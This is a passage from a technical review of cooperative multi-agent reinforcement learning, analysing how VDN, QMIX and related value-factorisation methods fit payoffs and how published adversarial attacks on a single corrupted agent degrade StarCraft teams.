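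Q_tot(a_1, a_2) = E[r | a_1] + E[r | a_2] − E[r]

where E[r | a_1] is the average reward when agent 1 takes a_1 and agent 2 behaves as it currently does. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives a closed-form update for additive mixers in multi-step tasks, also on the assumption that agents explore separately, and uses it to study how the fit depends on the data.

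The next table applies this to the corner game. "Mostly A" means that both agents currently prefer A and explore 5 per cent of the time, and "mostly B" means the same for B. The numbers are calculated best fits, so they don't include random variation from training.

| Mixer | Training data | Both play A | Only one plays A | Neither plays A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | | 8 | −12 | 0 |
| Sum | uniform | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 |
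| Sum | mostly A | 8.0 | −11.0 | −29.9 |
| Sum | mostly B | −22.9 | −11.5 | 0.0 |
| Monotonic | uniform | 8.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Monotonic | mostly A | 8.0 | −11.8 | −11.8 |
| Monotonic | mostly B | −11.8 | −11.8 | 0.0 |

With near-greedy data, both mixers correctly estimate the value of the team's usual joint action. They also estimate fairly accurately how much value is lost when one agent deviates from it for a single step, if the training data includes enough examples. These estimates are better than the fits to uniform data would lead one to expect, so VDN's structure alone doesn't prevent it from estimating the loss from a single mistake.

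The large errors concern how the rest of the team should respond to an attack. Suppose the team has settled on A and an attacker forces agent 2 to play B, so the team gets −12. If agent 1 also switched to B, the team would get 0, but the sum predicts −29.9 and the monotonic mixer predicts no gain. Under either mixer, agent 1's ranking of its own actions cannot depend on what agent 2 does at the same moment. Agent 1 can adapt only afterwards, if it observes that something is wrong, and then it relies on utilities for histories that were rare in training.

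Son and colleagues tested how the training data affects VDN and QMIX on a larger task, in which ten agents each choose how much of a resource to use and the reward is highest when total use is close to a target. Both methods reached the best solution when exploration shrank over time, but did much worse when exploration stayed fully random. With shrinking exploration, they had succeeded by fitting the payoffs well in the region they already visited.

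### Suboptimal stable points

The two "mostly" cases in the table also show how a team gets stuck. The fitted values favor whichever action both agents already prefer, A or B. If they prefer B, the fitted value of the best joint action is far below 0, so further training at that exploration rate doesn't change the team's choice.

To test whether a joint action is a stable point, Tao and colleagues assume that the team currently prefers it. This fixes everything in training that depends on the preference, such as which joint actions exploration visits most. They then work out the best fit, and the action is stable if that fit ranks it highest. It is strongly stable if every equally good fit ranks it highest, and weakly stable if only some do. A team is sure of finding the best joint action from any starting point only if that action is strongly stable and all others are unstable.

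None of the QMIX successors analysed meets this standard. QPLEX can represent the right values but has several inferior stable points. ResQ adds a correction term to a monotonic mixer. Its only stable point is the best joint action, but that point is only weakly stable, so training can reach it and then move away.

Their remedy, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), makes the agents choose repeatedly before they act. A separate network with no monotonic restriction learns the value of each joint action. The first round fits a monotonic mixer to those values as usual. Each later round subtracts the value of the previous choice from every joint action's value and sets negative results to zero. In the version of the corner game with 3 and 5, the first round picks the joint action worth 5. In the second round, the corner becomes 8 − 5 = 3 and everything else becomes 0. This removes the −12s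 that made A look dangerous, so a monotonic mixer picks the corner. When a further round brings no improvement, the process stops and the agents take the previous round's choice.

Tao and colleagues tested this on a hunting task with eight predators, in which capturing a prey takes at least two predators and one that tries alone earns the team a penalty. With no penalty, all the methods did well. As the penalty grew to 5 points, the older methods learned to avoid capturing and scored about zero, while MRVF kept hunting. Son and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in 2019, when teams of four trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey. These failures matter for security because they happened without an attacker. Exploration guarantees that a teammate will sometimes fail to join in, and that was enough to make the agents give up on cooperation.

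On SMAC the gap was much smaller. MRVF had the best or nearly the best final win rate in six scenarios, QMIX in three, and QPLEX in only one. Tao and colleagues explain that one unit's action in a single step has little effect on a StarCraft battle, so the payoffs are close to monotonic. QMIX's good results on SMAC are therefore weak evidence about tasks where a single wrong move does a lot of damage.

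MRVF also requires agents to communicate before every move, a drawback that its benchmark scores don't measure. In every round after the first, each agent's network needs the whole team's previous choice as input, and the stopping rule needs the joint value network. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the communication requirement when they describe the method as a form of multi-round communication. A corrupted agent could announce one action and take another, which isn't possible in ordinary VDN and QMIX teams because their agents don't announce actions.

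### Weighted and less restricted mixers

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the monotonic mixer and changes the loss. Errors on joint actions that look better than the current choice count fully, and errors on the others are multiplied by a factor α below 1. An unrestricted joint value network, trained alongside, estimates which joint actions are better. The paper includes a proof that two such weightings recover the best joint action for any payoffs, in an idealised setting. Tao and colleagues give a payoff table for which they say the best joint action is not stable at any α. The two claims are hard to reconcile as stated, but the hunting task supports Tao and colleagues' claim, since Weighted QMIX worked only with moderate penalties.

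This weighting makes the monotonic value worse at predicting damage. It improves the choice of joint action by allowing the value to be less accurate for bad joint actions, and a joint action with a failed teammate is usually bad.

Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, makes the same trade. It learns an unrestricted joint value and a sum of utilities side by side. The sum must equal the joint value at the team's preferred joint action, but elsewhere it only has to be at least as high. In the corner game, QTRAN's sum valued the best joint action at 8.00 and the case where agent 2 switches to B at 6.13. The agents chose correctly, but someone using the sum as a forecast would expect the team to lose about 2 points if agent 2 failed, when it would lose 20. QTRAN's unrestricted network valued that case at −12.02, close to the true −12. That accuracy may not carry over to large tasks, where such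 a network has to learn from the same near-greedy data, and Rashid and colleagues report that QTRAN performed poorly on SMAC.

### The cost of a teammate that keeps failing

Even a perfect joint value would understate the harm from a teammate that stays corrupted. The training target assumes the best joint action from the next step on, so when one unit idles, Q_tot estimates the return if that unit idles once and the whole team then plays as well as it can. Suppose the unit would deal 1 point of damage per step for the next 20 steps, with no discounting. Idling once lowers the correct joint value by 1, but idling for all 20 steps lowers the team's return by 20, and by more if surviving enemy units then kill its teammates.

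The way Q_tot is trained suggests that it is a better guide to good joint play than to the harm done by a failed teammate. None of the experiments above measured the error of Q_tot while one agent kept acting badly, so the size of that error in a trained StarCraft team is unknown. The error also affects attackers who use Q_tot to choose the victim's actions. The action with the lowest joint value is the worst single mistake, but it may not be the first step of the most damaging sequence.

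## What one corrupted agent can reach

Once a VDN or QMIX team is deployed without its mixer, nothing connects the agents' networks. Much of what an attacker can do with one agent therefore follows from the architecture alone. The results below are derived from it rather than measured, except where an experiment is named.

### From the victim to its teammates

Suppose an attacker alters what one agent, the victim, observes at step t. The effect can spread only in this order:

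1. The victim's network computes different utilities and stores a different memory.
2. If another legal action now has the highest utility, the victim takes it.
3. The environment moves to a different next state and may pay a different reward.
4. At step t + 1, teammates that can observe the change may choose differently.

At step t, each teammate takes the action with the highest utility given its own history, which contains nothing from the victim's sensors, so the attack doesn't change the teammate's action at that step. If the false observation changes the victim's utilities but not which action has the highest utility, the attack has no immediate effect, though the victim's altered memory may change a later choice. The effect of an action attack spreads in the same way once the victim acts.

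On 2s3z, teammates can react to the victim's position, health and last action while they can see it, but if it moves out of sight they can't tell whether it has died. The victim can also harm teammates that observe nothing unusual, because the enemy units react to it too. For example, if it holds back, the enemy can concentrate its fire on the other four agents.

Communication gives a corrupted agent a more direct way to affect its teammates. Sunehag and colleagues also built versions of VDN with information channels, which feed the output of one agent's first layer or recurrent layer into its teammate's network. A false observation then enters the teammate's calculation before either agent has acted. Rashid and colleagues describe a 2019 method in which an agent uses its teammates' messages only when its two best actions have nearly equal utilities. False messages would influence an agent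 only in those cases, which are also when its choice is easiest to change.

An independent Q-learner with the same agent network gives an attacker the same path, so any difference in damage must come from the learned policies. These can differ in how easily a false observation changes the victim's choice, how much the team relied on the victim, and how well its teammates cope with a situation they rarely met in training. The architecture doesn't determine which training method does better on any of these.

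### The worst action for one victim

Because QMIX's mixer is monotonic, an attacker can find the victim's worst action, as ranked by Q_tot, without having the mixer. Fix the teammates' actions and let f be the mixer in the current state. If ℓ is the victim's lowest utility among its legal actions and q is the utility of any other legal action, then

f(ℓ, teammates' utilities) ≤ f(q, teammates' utilities)

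because f never decreases in any input. The lowest-utility action therefore has the lowest Q_tot, whatever the state and whatever the teammates are doing. It may share that place with other actions. If the victim's slope is zero all the way from ℓ to q, both actions give the same Q_tot. In VDN the slope is always 1, so only actions with equal utilities tie.

The restriction to legal actions matters because the network also outputs utilities for illegal ones, such as attacks on enemies that are out of range. Agents never take those actions, so training never directly corrects their utilities, and the lowest output overall may belong to an illegal action.

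Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) define two attack rules in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. "Local worst" picks the victim's lowest-utility action. "QMIX worst" passes the utility of each available action through the mixer and picks the action with the lowest Q_tot. Apart from ties, both rules must pick the same action from the same history, so an attacker doesn't need the mixer to find the action with the lowest Q_tot. The two rules performed almost equally well in their tests on 2s3z.

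IGM alone would not be enough for this result, because Son and colleagues' definition covers only the best action and leaves the order of the rest open. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), a successor to QMIX, uses that freedom. It computes an advantage for each action by subtracting the agent's highest utility from that action's utility, so the best action scores 0 and the others score less. It then multiplies each advantage by a positive weight that may depend on the whole joint action.

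Suppose a victim's three actions have utilities 5, 3 and 0, and its teammates all play their best actions. The victim's advantages are 0, −2 and −5. If the weight is 4 when the victim takes the second action and 1 when it takes the third, the joint advantages are 0, −8 and −5. The first action is still the best, so IGM holds, but the worst action by Q_tot is now the second. An attacker who has only the agent networks would wrongly pick the third, because it has the lowest utility.

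### Several victims

With more than one victim, the attacker can switch the victims to their lowest-utility actions one at a time, and each switch leaves Q_tot the same or lower. The worst joint action for any fixed set of victims is therefore the one in which each victim takes its own lowest-utility action. For two victims on 2s3z, the attacker compares 22 utilities instead of 121 action combinations, and the two corrupted agents don't need to communicate. This argument is the proof of IGM with minimums in place of maximums, and it also depends on monotonicity.

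QMIX's mixer also restricts how the losses from several victims can add up. An agent's slope can't rise when a teammate's utility falls, so corrupting one agent never increases the extra loss in Q_tot from corrupting another. When losses follow this pattern, choosing victims one by one, each time taking the one that adds the largest loss, achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest possible total for the same number of victims, by a standard result in optimisation.

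Real teams can behave in the opposite way. In the altered two-step game from earlier, with payoffs of 0, 7, 7 and 8, losing one agent lowers the payoff by 1 and losing both lowers it by 8. The closest fit under either mixer estimates these losses as 4 and 8. An attacker relying on this fit would overestimate the damage from corrupting one agent and would not see that the agents back each other up.

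### Choosing the victim

If the attacker can corrupt only one agent, Q_tot also suggests which. Define an agent's gap as its highest utility minus its lowest. When the mixer is close to linear, moving one agent from its best action to its worst lowers Q_tot by the gap times the agent's mixer slope. Here are three agents with made-up numbers:

| Agent | Gap | Loss under VDN | QMIX slope | Loss under QMIX |
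|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Based on the table, an attacker would target agent 1 under VDN and agent 2 under QMIX, even though agent 2's gap is less than half as large as agent 1's. The table gives both teams the same utilities to isolate the effect of the mixer, but real VDN and QMIX teams would learn different ones.

A QMIX agent's gap means little without its slope. If training had made agent 1's utilities ten times larger and its weights in the mixer ten times smaller, Q_tot and every agent's choices would be the same. But agent 1's gap would be 50, so an attacker who ranked agents by gap would still choose it wrongly, and with more confidence. The larger gap would not make agent 1 harder to fool, because a given false observation would also change its utilities by ten times as much.

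In VDN, the gap between an agent's action values is on the scale of the joint value. An independent learner's gap is also on the scale of the team's return, because each learner estimates that return directly. In QMIX, the mixing network rescales each agent's values, so an attacker who has copied only the agents cannot tell how much a gap affects the joint value. This gives little protection on 2s3z, where the attacker could try all five agents.

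Slope times gap is also an upper limit on the loss in Q_tot, because the slope of an ELU mixer never rises as an agent's utility drops. In the earlier two-unit example, agent 1 had a utility of 4 and a slope of 1.5. If its utility fell to −4, slope times gap would predict a loss of 12, but Q_tot would fall by only about 8.5. The error should be small on the SMAC maps where Rashid and colleagues found nearly linear mixing.

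Since the slopes depend on the state, the agent whose corruption does the most damage can change from one step to the next. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that exploits this. At every step, it searches for the victims and actions that minimise a joint value, then alters those victims' observations to provoke the chosen actions. The search uses differential evolution, which maintains a set of candidate solutions (400 here) and creates new ones by adding a scaled difference between two candidates to a third.

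An evolutionary search seems unnecessarily complex for small teams. With one victim on 2s3z there are at most 5 × 11 = 55 candidates, fewer than the algorithm's starting population, and with two there are at most 1,210. If the joint value comes from a monotonic mixer, only each victim's lowest-utility action matters, which leaves 5 candidates for one victim and 10 for two. The search makes more sense for larger teams and for joint values that aren't monotonic in the agents' utilities.

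### Q_tot as a guide for the attacker

An attacker needs the mixer's weights and the global state to rank victims by QMIX's own Q_tot, but deployed agents have neither. Q_tot's values for bad actions may also be unreliable, an objection Lin and colleagues also raise.

Zhou and Liu get round part of this by training a new joint value network on the finished team's play, with some random actions mixed in. They use Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target contains the joint action the team actually takes next, a′, in place of the best one:

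y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

This supplies the missing network and gives it more experience of bad actions. The attacker still needs the global state as input.

In their test on 2s3z with one victim per step, the VDN team won 87 per cent of its battles when VDN's Q_tot guided the attack, and 52 per cent when the Sarsa network did. The QMIX team won 52 per cent either way. Each test had only about 32 battles, but the difference for VDN is too large to be noise. They conclude that VDN's Q_tot estimates the value of joint actions poorly.

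Another possible explanation is that the attack guided by VDN's Q_tot chose harmful actions that the victim never took. In VDN, the lowest Q_tot always belongs to the victim and action with the largest gap between that action's utility and the utility of the victim's preferred action. A false observation has to close this whole gap, which is hard when the gap is large. Suppose each feature may change by at most 0.1, as in Zhou and Liu's tests, and the absolute values of the gap's gradients sum to 30. The false observation can then shift the gap by at most about 0.1 × 30 = 3, which is enough to close a gap of 2 but not one of 5. Lin and colleagues found that their search for false observations sometimes failed when the gap was too large.

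### Why a lasting attack needs planning

Even a correct Q_tot covers only a single mistake followed by good play, and the Sarsa value has much the same limit. An attacker with lasting control wants the sequence of victim actions that minimises the total reward. Lin and colleagues point out that if the teammates' policies are fixed, they can count as part of the victim's environment. The attack is then a reinforcement learning problem with a single agent. The training targets show the difference:

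Team: r + γ max Q_tot(next history, next joint action)
Attacker: r + γ min W(next history, next victim action)

W is the return when the victim keeps doing as much harm as it can and its teammates follow their usual policies.

In a simple example, a guard is at a gate with two steps left. At the gate, it can do its job, idle and lose the team 3 points, or walk away and lose the team 1. If it is away at the last step, it can return with no further loss or stay away and lose 10 more. A correct Q_tot values walking away as if the guard will then return, so it rates idling as the worse mistake. An attacker who minimises Q_tot at every step therefore makes the guard idle twice, for a loss of 6, while one who plans ahead makes it walk away and stay away, for a loss of 11.

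An attacker can choose the wrong victim in the same way. Based on QMIX's values in the table above, the attacker would choose agent 2, whose mistake loses the team 6 points. But if agent 2 can make that mistake only once, while agent 3 can lose the team 1 point on each of 20 steps, agent 3 is the better target for a lasting attack.

Lin and colleagues trained such an attacker with deep Q-learning. To learn which actions to force, the attacker needs only the victim's observations, the team reward and the ability to run the team in its environment. It doesn't need Q_tot, so the same procedure works against independent learners. In the replays, both one-step rules made the victim walk out of sight and hide until its team had lost. The trained attacker also hid the victim at first, but sent it towards the enemy once the team was nearly beaten. The victim sometimes lured teammates along.

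An attacker with several victims has to train a team. Zhou and Liu note that finding the best joint attack on a fixed set of victims is itself a Dec-POMDP, so one could train the attackers with VDN or QMIX. The drawback is that each new set of victims needs a new training run. Covering all pairs on 2s3z would take ten runs, which is feasible, but the number grows quickly with team size.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study the choice of which agents to attack in large teams where each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others' states and actions. The attacker picks k agents at the start of an episode and keeps them until it ends. They prove that finding the most damaging set is NP-hard in general, and for 100 victims among 1,000 agents there are more than 10^139 possible sets. The proof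 is compatible with the easy rule for monotonic mixers because that rule covers only one step, a given set of victims and a learned value, while the proof concerns lasting harm in an arbitrary environment, which has no such structure.

Their method estimates each agent's worst-case value from recordings of normal play, which avoids training an attack for every set of victims. It then adds victims one at a time, either greedily or with a learned selection policy. In 17 of 18 tasks, it found more damaging sets than the methods they compared it with.

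## Attacks on one agent of a trained team

Lin and colleagues seem to have published the first attack on a trained QMIX team in 2020, and researchers still copy their set-up. The QMIX team they attacked almost never lost on 2s3z. They picked one of its two Stalkers as the victim and left the other four units with their trained policies. They then looked for the Stalker actions that would hurt the team most, and for false observations that would make the Stalker take them.

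### One Stalker under direct control

Lin and colleagues first dictated the Stalker's actions and left its sensors alone. They ran 500 battles for each way of choosing the actions. SMAC scales rewards so that the team can earn at most 20 per battle.

| How the attacker chose the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.80 |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40 |
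| Lowest Q_tot ("QMIX worst") | 10.58 | 1.41 |
| Lowest own utility ("local worst") | 10.52 | 1.00 |
| Learned policy | 9.39 | 0 |
| Learned policy with a penalty | 9.35 | 0 |

The penalty in the last row discouraged the attacker from picking actions that the Stalker rates far below its top-rated action, because those are harder to induce with false observations. The paper's abstract gives the unattacked team's win rate as 98.9 per cent, while its table gives 99.80. Lin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to affect any of these comparisons.

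When one agent acted at random, the team won about 17 of its 500 battles, so even a perfect attacker could lower the win rate by only another 3.4 points. The attacks are easier to compare by reward, which fell by 8.90 with random actions and by 10.65 with the most damaging learned policy. The drop from random actions was thus 84 per cent as large.

Lin and colleagues did not test a Stalker that stands still, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from losing one unit in five. They suspected that cooperation makes a team more vulnerable to the failure of one member, but testing that idea would also require a comparison with a team trained in another way.

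Because the mixer is monotonic, the two middle rules should pick the same action except in ties. The results fit this. The team won about seven battles under one rule and five under the other, a difference in win rate of 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.7. But many pairs of rules would look alike with win rates this close to zero. The average rewards of 10.58 and 10.52 are slightly better evidence, since random actions gave a noticeably higher average of 11.10.

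Planning ahead lowered the team's reward by about 1.1 points more than either one-step rule did. Part of this difference may come from the trained attacker sometimes luring teammates along. The attacker also tended to send the Stalker to its death once the battle was nearly lost, but that alone can't explain the difference, because SMAC's reward counts damage to the enemy and not the team's own casualties.

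### The same harm through false observations

The attacker needs more access to produce the false observations than to choose the actions. It also needs the Stalker's network and live sensor readings, which on this map are 96 features between −1 and 1.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack, moves every feature by the same small amount, each in the direction that most weakens the network's current choice. Under this attack, the team still won 28.7 per cent of its battles, far more than when the Stalker acted at random. FGSM made the Stalker take wrong actions, but wrong actions aren't always harmful. Applying FGSM repeatedly to push the Stalker towards its lowest-utility action reduced the win rate to 7.33 per cent. The changes added up to about 20 across the 96 features.

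Changing an agent's action is difficult because its utilities tend to rise and fall together. If a false observation shows the Stalker with less health, all its utilities drop, since a wounded Stalker is bad for the team whatever it does next. The ranking of the actions hardly changes, and the agent chooses its action by ranking alone. Lin and colleagues therefore altered features in pairs, chosen to raise the target action's utility while lowering the others overall. They tried larger changes only when small ones failed.

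When the penalised policy chose the targets for this method, the team won none of its 100 battles. Its reward fell by 10.62, almost exactly as much as under direct control. The absolute changes to all 96 features added up to 8.33 on average (the L1 norm).

That total averages 0.087 per feature, or about 4 per cent of the range, but the method doesn't spread its changes evenly. Moving eight features by half their range would give nearly the same total, and a monitor that checks features one at a time might well notice those changes. But the distribution of the changes peaked near zero, so on many steps the attacker had to alter very little. Some SMAC features, such as the type of a unit, can take only a few values, and a value in between would reveal the attack. Lin and colleagues also ran the attack on the continuous features alone and saw no major difference.

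When each adjustment had a small fixed size of 0.1, the team won 83 per cent of its battles against the learned policy and 81 per cent against the penalised one, but only 2 per cent against the local-worst rule. Lin and colleagues attribute failed attempts to large differences in utility between the target action and the preferred one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest-utility action has the largest difference. Perhaps a planned attack loses more of its effect than the local-worst rule does when the victim takes the target action only occasionally. A Stalker that takes it on only some steps stays in the battle, in situations that were rare in the training of the attacker's network. The result also makes it less likely that large differences in utility alone explain why VDN's own Q_tot was such a poor guide in the tests by Zhou and Liu.

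### A different victim at every step

Lin and colleagues attacked only QMIX. In 2023, Zhou and Liu attacked QMIX and VDN on four SMAC maps, changing each feature by at most 0.1. Their attacker computes the false observations from the victims' networks. It also needs access to every agent's sensors, because it can choose a new victim at each step. In their "one victim" results, the victim can therefore change during a battle, which is a different threat from a single Stalker that stays compromised throughout.

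The table shows win rates in per cent, each from about 32 battles. The FGSM attack targets a random agent at every step, while Zhou and Liu's attack searches for the most damaging victim and action.

| Map | Team | No attack | FGSM, one victim | Search, one victim | Search, two victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | QMIX | 97 | 90 | 84 | 29 |
| 8m | VDN | 100 | 68 | 68 | 6 |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 97 | 65 | 52 | 10 |
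| 2s3z | VDN | 90 | 45 | 52 | 6 |
| 3s5z | QMIX | 90 | 65 | 32 | 0 |
| 3s5z | VDN | 84 | 42 | 6 | 0 |
| 3s6z | QMIX | 90 | 61 | 35 | 6 |

Zhou and Liu left VDN out on 3s6z because it played poorly there even without an attack. On 2s3z, QMIX still won about half its battles with one victim, whereas the team in Lin and colleagues' study won none. The limit on each feature probably explains part of this difference. The change of victim between steps may also contribute, because a misled agent can correct itself at the next step unless the attacker picks it again.

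Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect. QMIX on 2s3z won 97 per cent of its battles without noise, 100 per cent with noise on one agent and 94 per cent with noise on two. Lin and colleagues measured a win rate of only 3.4 per cent for random actions. Random actions do more damage because they ignore the controller's ranking of actions, whereas small random errors in a sensor rarely change which action ranks first.

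VDN did worse than QMIX under FGSM on all three maps where Zhou and Liu tested both, by 20 to 23 points. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but the small number of battles is unlikely to explain all three. Under the search with one victim, VDN was well behind QMIX on 3s5z and level with it on 2s3z. These results are not enough to conclude that summing the agents' utilities makes a team fragile, because two teams trained by the same method can also differ, and Zhou and Liu report no repeated training runs that would show by how much.

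The comparison between the two attacks doesn't separate the effect of choosing the victim from the effect of choosing the harmful action, because the search chooses both and FGSM chooses neither. On 8m, where all eight units are Marines with the same job, a random victim is often as good a target as a chosen one. The search made the most difference on 3s5z, which has both Stalkers and Zealots.

On 2s3z, the search did no better than FGSM against VDN. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the Sarsa network that guides the search, which they say couldn't learn well because VDN played 2s3z too poorly. Their own figures don't support this explanation, since VDN won 90 per cent of its unattacked battles on 2s3z and only 84 per cent on 3s5z, where the search worked best.

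An attacker trained to output false observations directly did hardly better than noise, probably because a whole team has too many possible false observations to explore. Another attacker, which first learned which actions to force and then calculated the observations, did much better. It beat the search against QMIX on 8m with one victim (77 per cent, versus 84 for the search). But it was trained as if every agent were a victim, so the tests with one or two victims did not match its training.

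Zhou and Liu also tried guiding attacks on the VDN team with a joint value network trained on the QMIX team's games, and vice versa. On 8m, with one victim, the network from QMIX's games cut VDN's win rate to 29 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the network from VDN's own games. In most other cases, the other team's network worked about as well as the team's own. They present this as a step towards attacks without inside knowledge, which is true for choosing victims and actions, but the attacker still needs the victim's network to calculate the false observations.

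### Corrupting some of the actions

All these attackers acted at every step. *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon et al., 2022) measured what an attacker achieves by acting less often. The attacker took over one Marine of a QMIX team on 3m, a map with three Marines on each side, and replaced its actions on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the steps. It does this by intercepting the Marine's commands, without tampering with any sensors. The teammates are misled by what they see the Marine actually do.

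They compared four ways of attacking:

- random timing, which inserts actions from a random policy at random moments;
- strategic timing, which strikes only when the Marine's strongest preference among its actions is far above its weakest;
- a counterfactual attack, which looks for actions that push the teammates away from what they would otherwise have done;
- a zero-sum attack, which trains a policy to minimise the team's reward.

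In the white-box version, the attacker has the agents' policies, the reward function and the rules of the environment. The black-box attacker only watches the team play. From these observations, it trains models that imitate the agents and the environment's dynamics, and infers a reward function that would explain the agents' behaviour. Without an attack, the team won 95.5 per cent of its battles. The table gives the team's win rates in per cent when the attacker replaced a quarter or half of the actions.

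| Attack | A quarter, white-box | A quarter, black-box | Half, white-box | Half, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing | 32 | 47.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Strategic timing | 18 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 19 | 13.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Zero-sum | 21 | 52.8 | 5 | 14.4 |

Liu and colleagues write that an attack on a quarter of the steps lowers the win rate by at least 18 per cent, but their table shows the rate falling to 18 per cent, a drop of 77.5 percentage points. When the attacker controlled every step, the team's win rate was zero under every attack.

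The random-timing row gives a rough idea of how noisy these numbers are. Random actions at random moments should need no inside knowledge, yet the two versions differ by 15.5 points at a quarter of the steps and by 5 points in the opposite direction at half. Smaller differences elsewhere in the table therefore mean little. Using imitations does seem to have weakened the zero-sum attack, since the team's win rate was 52.8 per cent with them and 21 per cent without.

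Strategic timing beat random timing in every column. QMIX doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker without the mixer slopes could attack when the Marine has strong preferences but its choice matters little to the team. On 3m, the spread was evidently a good enough signal for timing the attacks.

According to the paper's summary, the attacks lowered team reward by 33 to 89.6 per cent. The 33 per cent comes from a task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks. Liu and colleagues trained that team with MADDPG, which trains a separate policy network for each agent with the help of central critics. Strategically timed attacks lowered the QMIX team's reward by 84 per cent in the white-box case and 89.6 per cent in the black-box case. The tasks are too different for this to show that QMIX is more vulnerable to attack. When one agent abandons its landmark, the others can still cover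 theirs, but when one Marine leaves a gunfight, the other two face three enemies. In a second MADDPG task, where two agents try to hide from an opponent which landmark is their target, strategically timed attacks lowered the team's reward by 85 to 87 per cent, about as much as with QMIX.

In the StarCraft replays, the compromised Marine usually kept away until its teammates had lost and then walked into the enemy, much as Lin and colleagues' trained Stalker did. Under the counterfactual attack, the Marine sometimes drew a teammate into starting the fight and then ran away.

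### Steering the teammates

That last behaviour points to a kind of harm that a count of missing units leaves out. A corrupted agent can stop helping, but it can also cause its healthy teammates to play badly. The counterfactual attack of Liu and colleagues tries to bring this about by maximising

KL( p(teammates' actions | usual action, s) ‖ p(teammates' actions | altered action, s) )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the attacker gets a larger reward the further its altered action moves the teammates from their usual behaviour. This goal is flawed because teammates can behave unusually without performing worse. The attack also has a practical weakness. Liu and colleagues found that because the imitations had learned from normal play, they predicted the teammates' reactions poorly in the abnormal situations the attack created, and the errors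 grew as the attack looked further ahead.

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses the first weakness by giving the attacker specific targets. The attacker controls one agent, can't alter anyone's observations and doesn't have access to the teammates' networks. It trains with the already trained team in a simulator, where it can use the global state, and afterwards acts only on its own observations.

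The natural way to measure its influence on teammate i is the mutual information between the attacker's action now, a_adv, and the teammate's next action, a_i′:

I = H(a_i′ | s, a_v) − H(a_i′ | s, a_v, a_adv)

Here a_v stands for the current actions of the healthy agents, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the teammate's next move when the attacker's action is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. An attacker can increase I without changing what its teammates do, by adapting to them and choosing actions after which they are easy to predict, which makes the second term small. In the tests, attackers with this bonus often did worse than attackers without one.

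Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term and direct the first toward target actions. A second learner picks a target action for each teammate at every step, and is trained to pick those that would hurt the team most in the long run. The attacker receives its ordinary reward for the team's failure, plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for bringing the teammates' predicted next actions close to their targets. With λ = 0, it is a plain trained attacker of the kind Lin and colleagues used, so comparing results with and without the bonus shows how much steering adds.

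The attack was the strongest in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 were from SMAC, and in the other six, agents controlled separate joints of a simulated robot. On the map 10m_vs_11m, the attack disrupted coordination among units that nobody had tampered with. They reached the enemy at different times, and the first to arrive died before the others came into range. The survivors also spread their shots over many enemies instead of killing them one by one.

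Li and colleagues also tested their attack on ten small wheeled robots trained to gather in one place. Under the competing attacks, the corrupted robot drove off and the others gathered as usual. Under Li and colleagues' attack, one healthy robot joined the corrupted robot instead of the group.

However, they trained all of these teams with MAPPO, not VDN or QMIX. The attack doesn't depend on MAPPO, because it only needs teammates that react to what they observe, as deployed VDN and QMIX agents also do. The replays of Lin and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, in which teammates were lured, are anecdotal evidence that QMIX agents can be steered. None of these studies measured how strongly QMIX agents can be steered, or whether they are easier or harder to steer than MAPPO agents.

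### Attackers who see only observations

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume the attacker has much less access than in earlier observation attacks. The attacker can read and slightly alter the agents' observations, but has no access to their policies, actions or rewards and no simulator to practise in. They tested the attack on MAPPO and QMIX teams, but not on VDN.

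Teammates in the same battle see overlapping parts of it. To concentrate their fire, for instance, several units must agree on which enemy is weakest. A change of a few hundredths in the enemy health each unit observes could make them choose different targets.

The attacker first records observations and trains a network f to predict each agent's observation o_i from those of all the others, o_−i. The network's error is

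J = (1/n) Σ ( f(o_−i) − o_i )²

The attack changes the agents' observations within a fixed limit to maximize J, so their views of the battle are no longer consistent with one another. Recordings of 1,000 steps were enough, and longer ones brought no noticeable gain.

A second version doesn't read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of positive and negative shifts, and the patterns for any two agents are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. This version did little better than random noise on three of the six StarCraft maps, but it beat the version with the trained network in some tasks where agents see very little.

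Andam and colleagues used three of the original SMAC maps and extended the evidence on QMIX to three from SMACv2, where memorised sequences of moves don't work. On average across the six maps, the trained-network attack tended to reduce QMIX's return by a larger percentage than MAPPO's when the limit on the changes was high. In a grid world where agents collect food, the damage to the two methods was almost equal.

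These results are less informative about a single corrupted agent, because the attack alters every agent's observations by default. Andam and colleagues also tested the attack on fewer agents, down to one, but the curves they show for these tests are for MAPPO. The attack generally stayed effective when it altered the observations of at least half the team.

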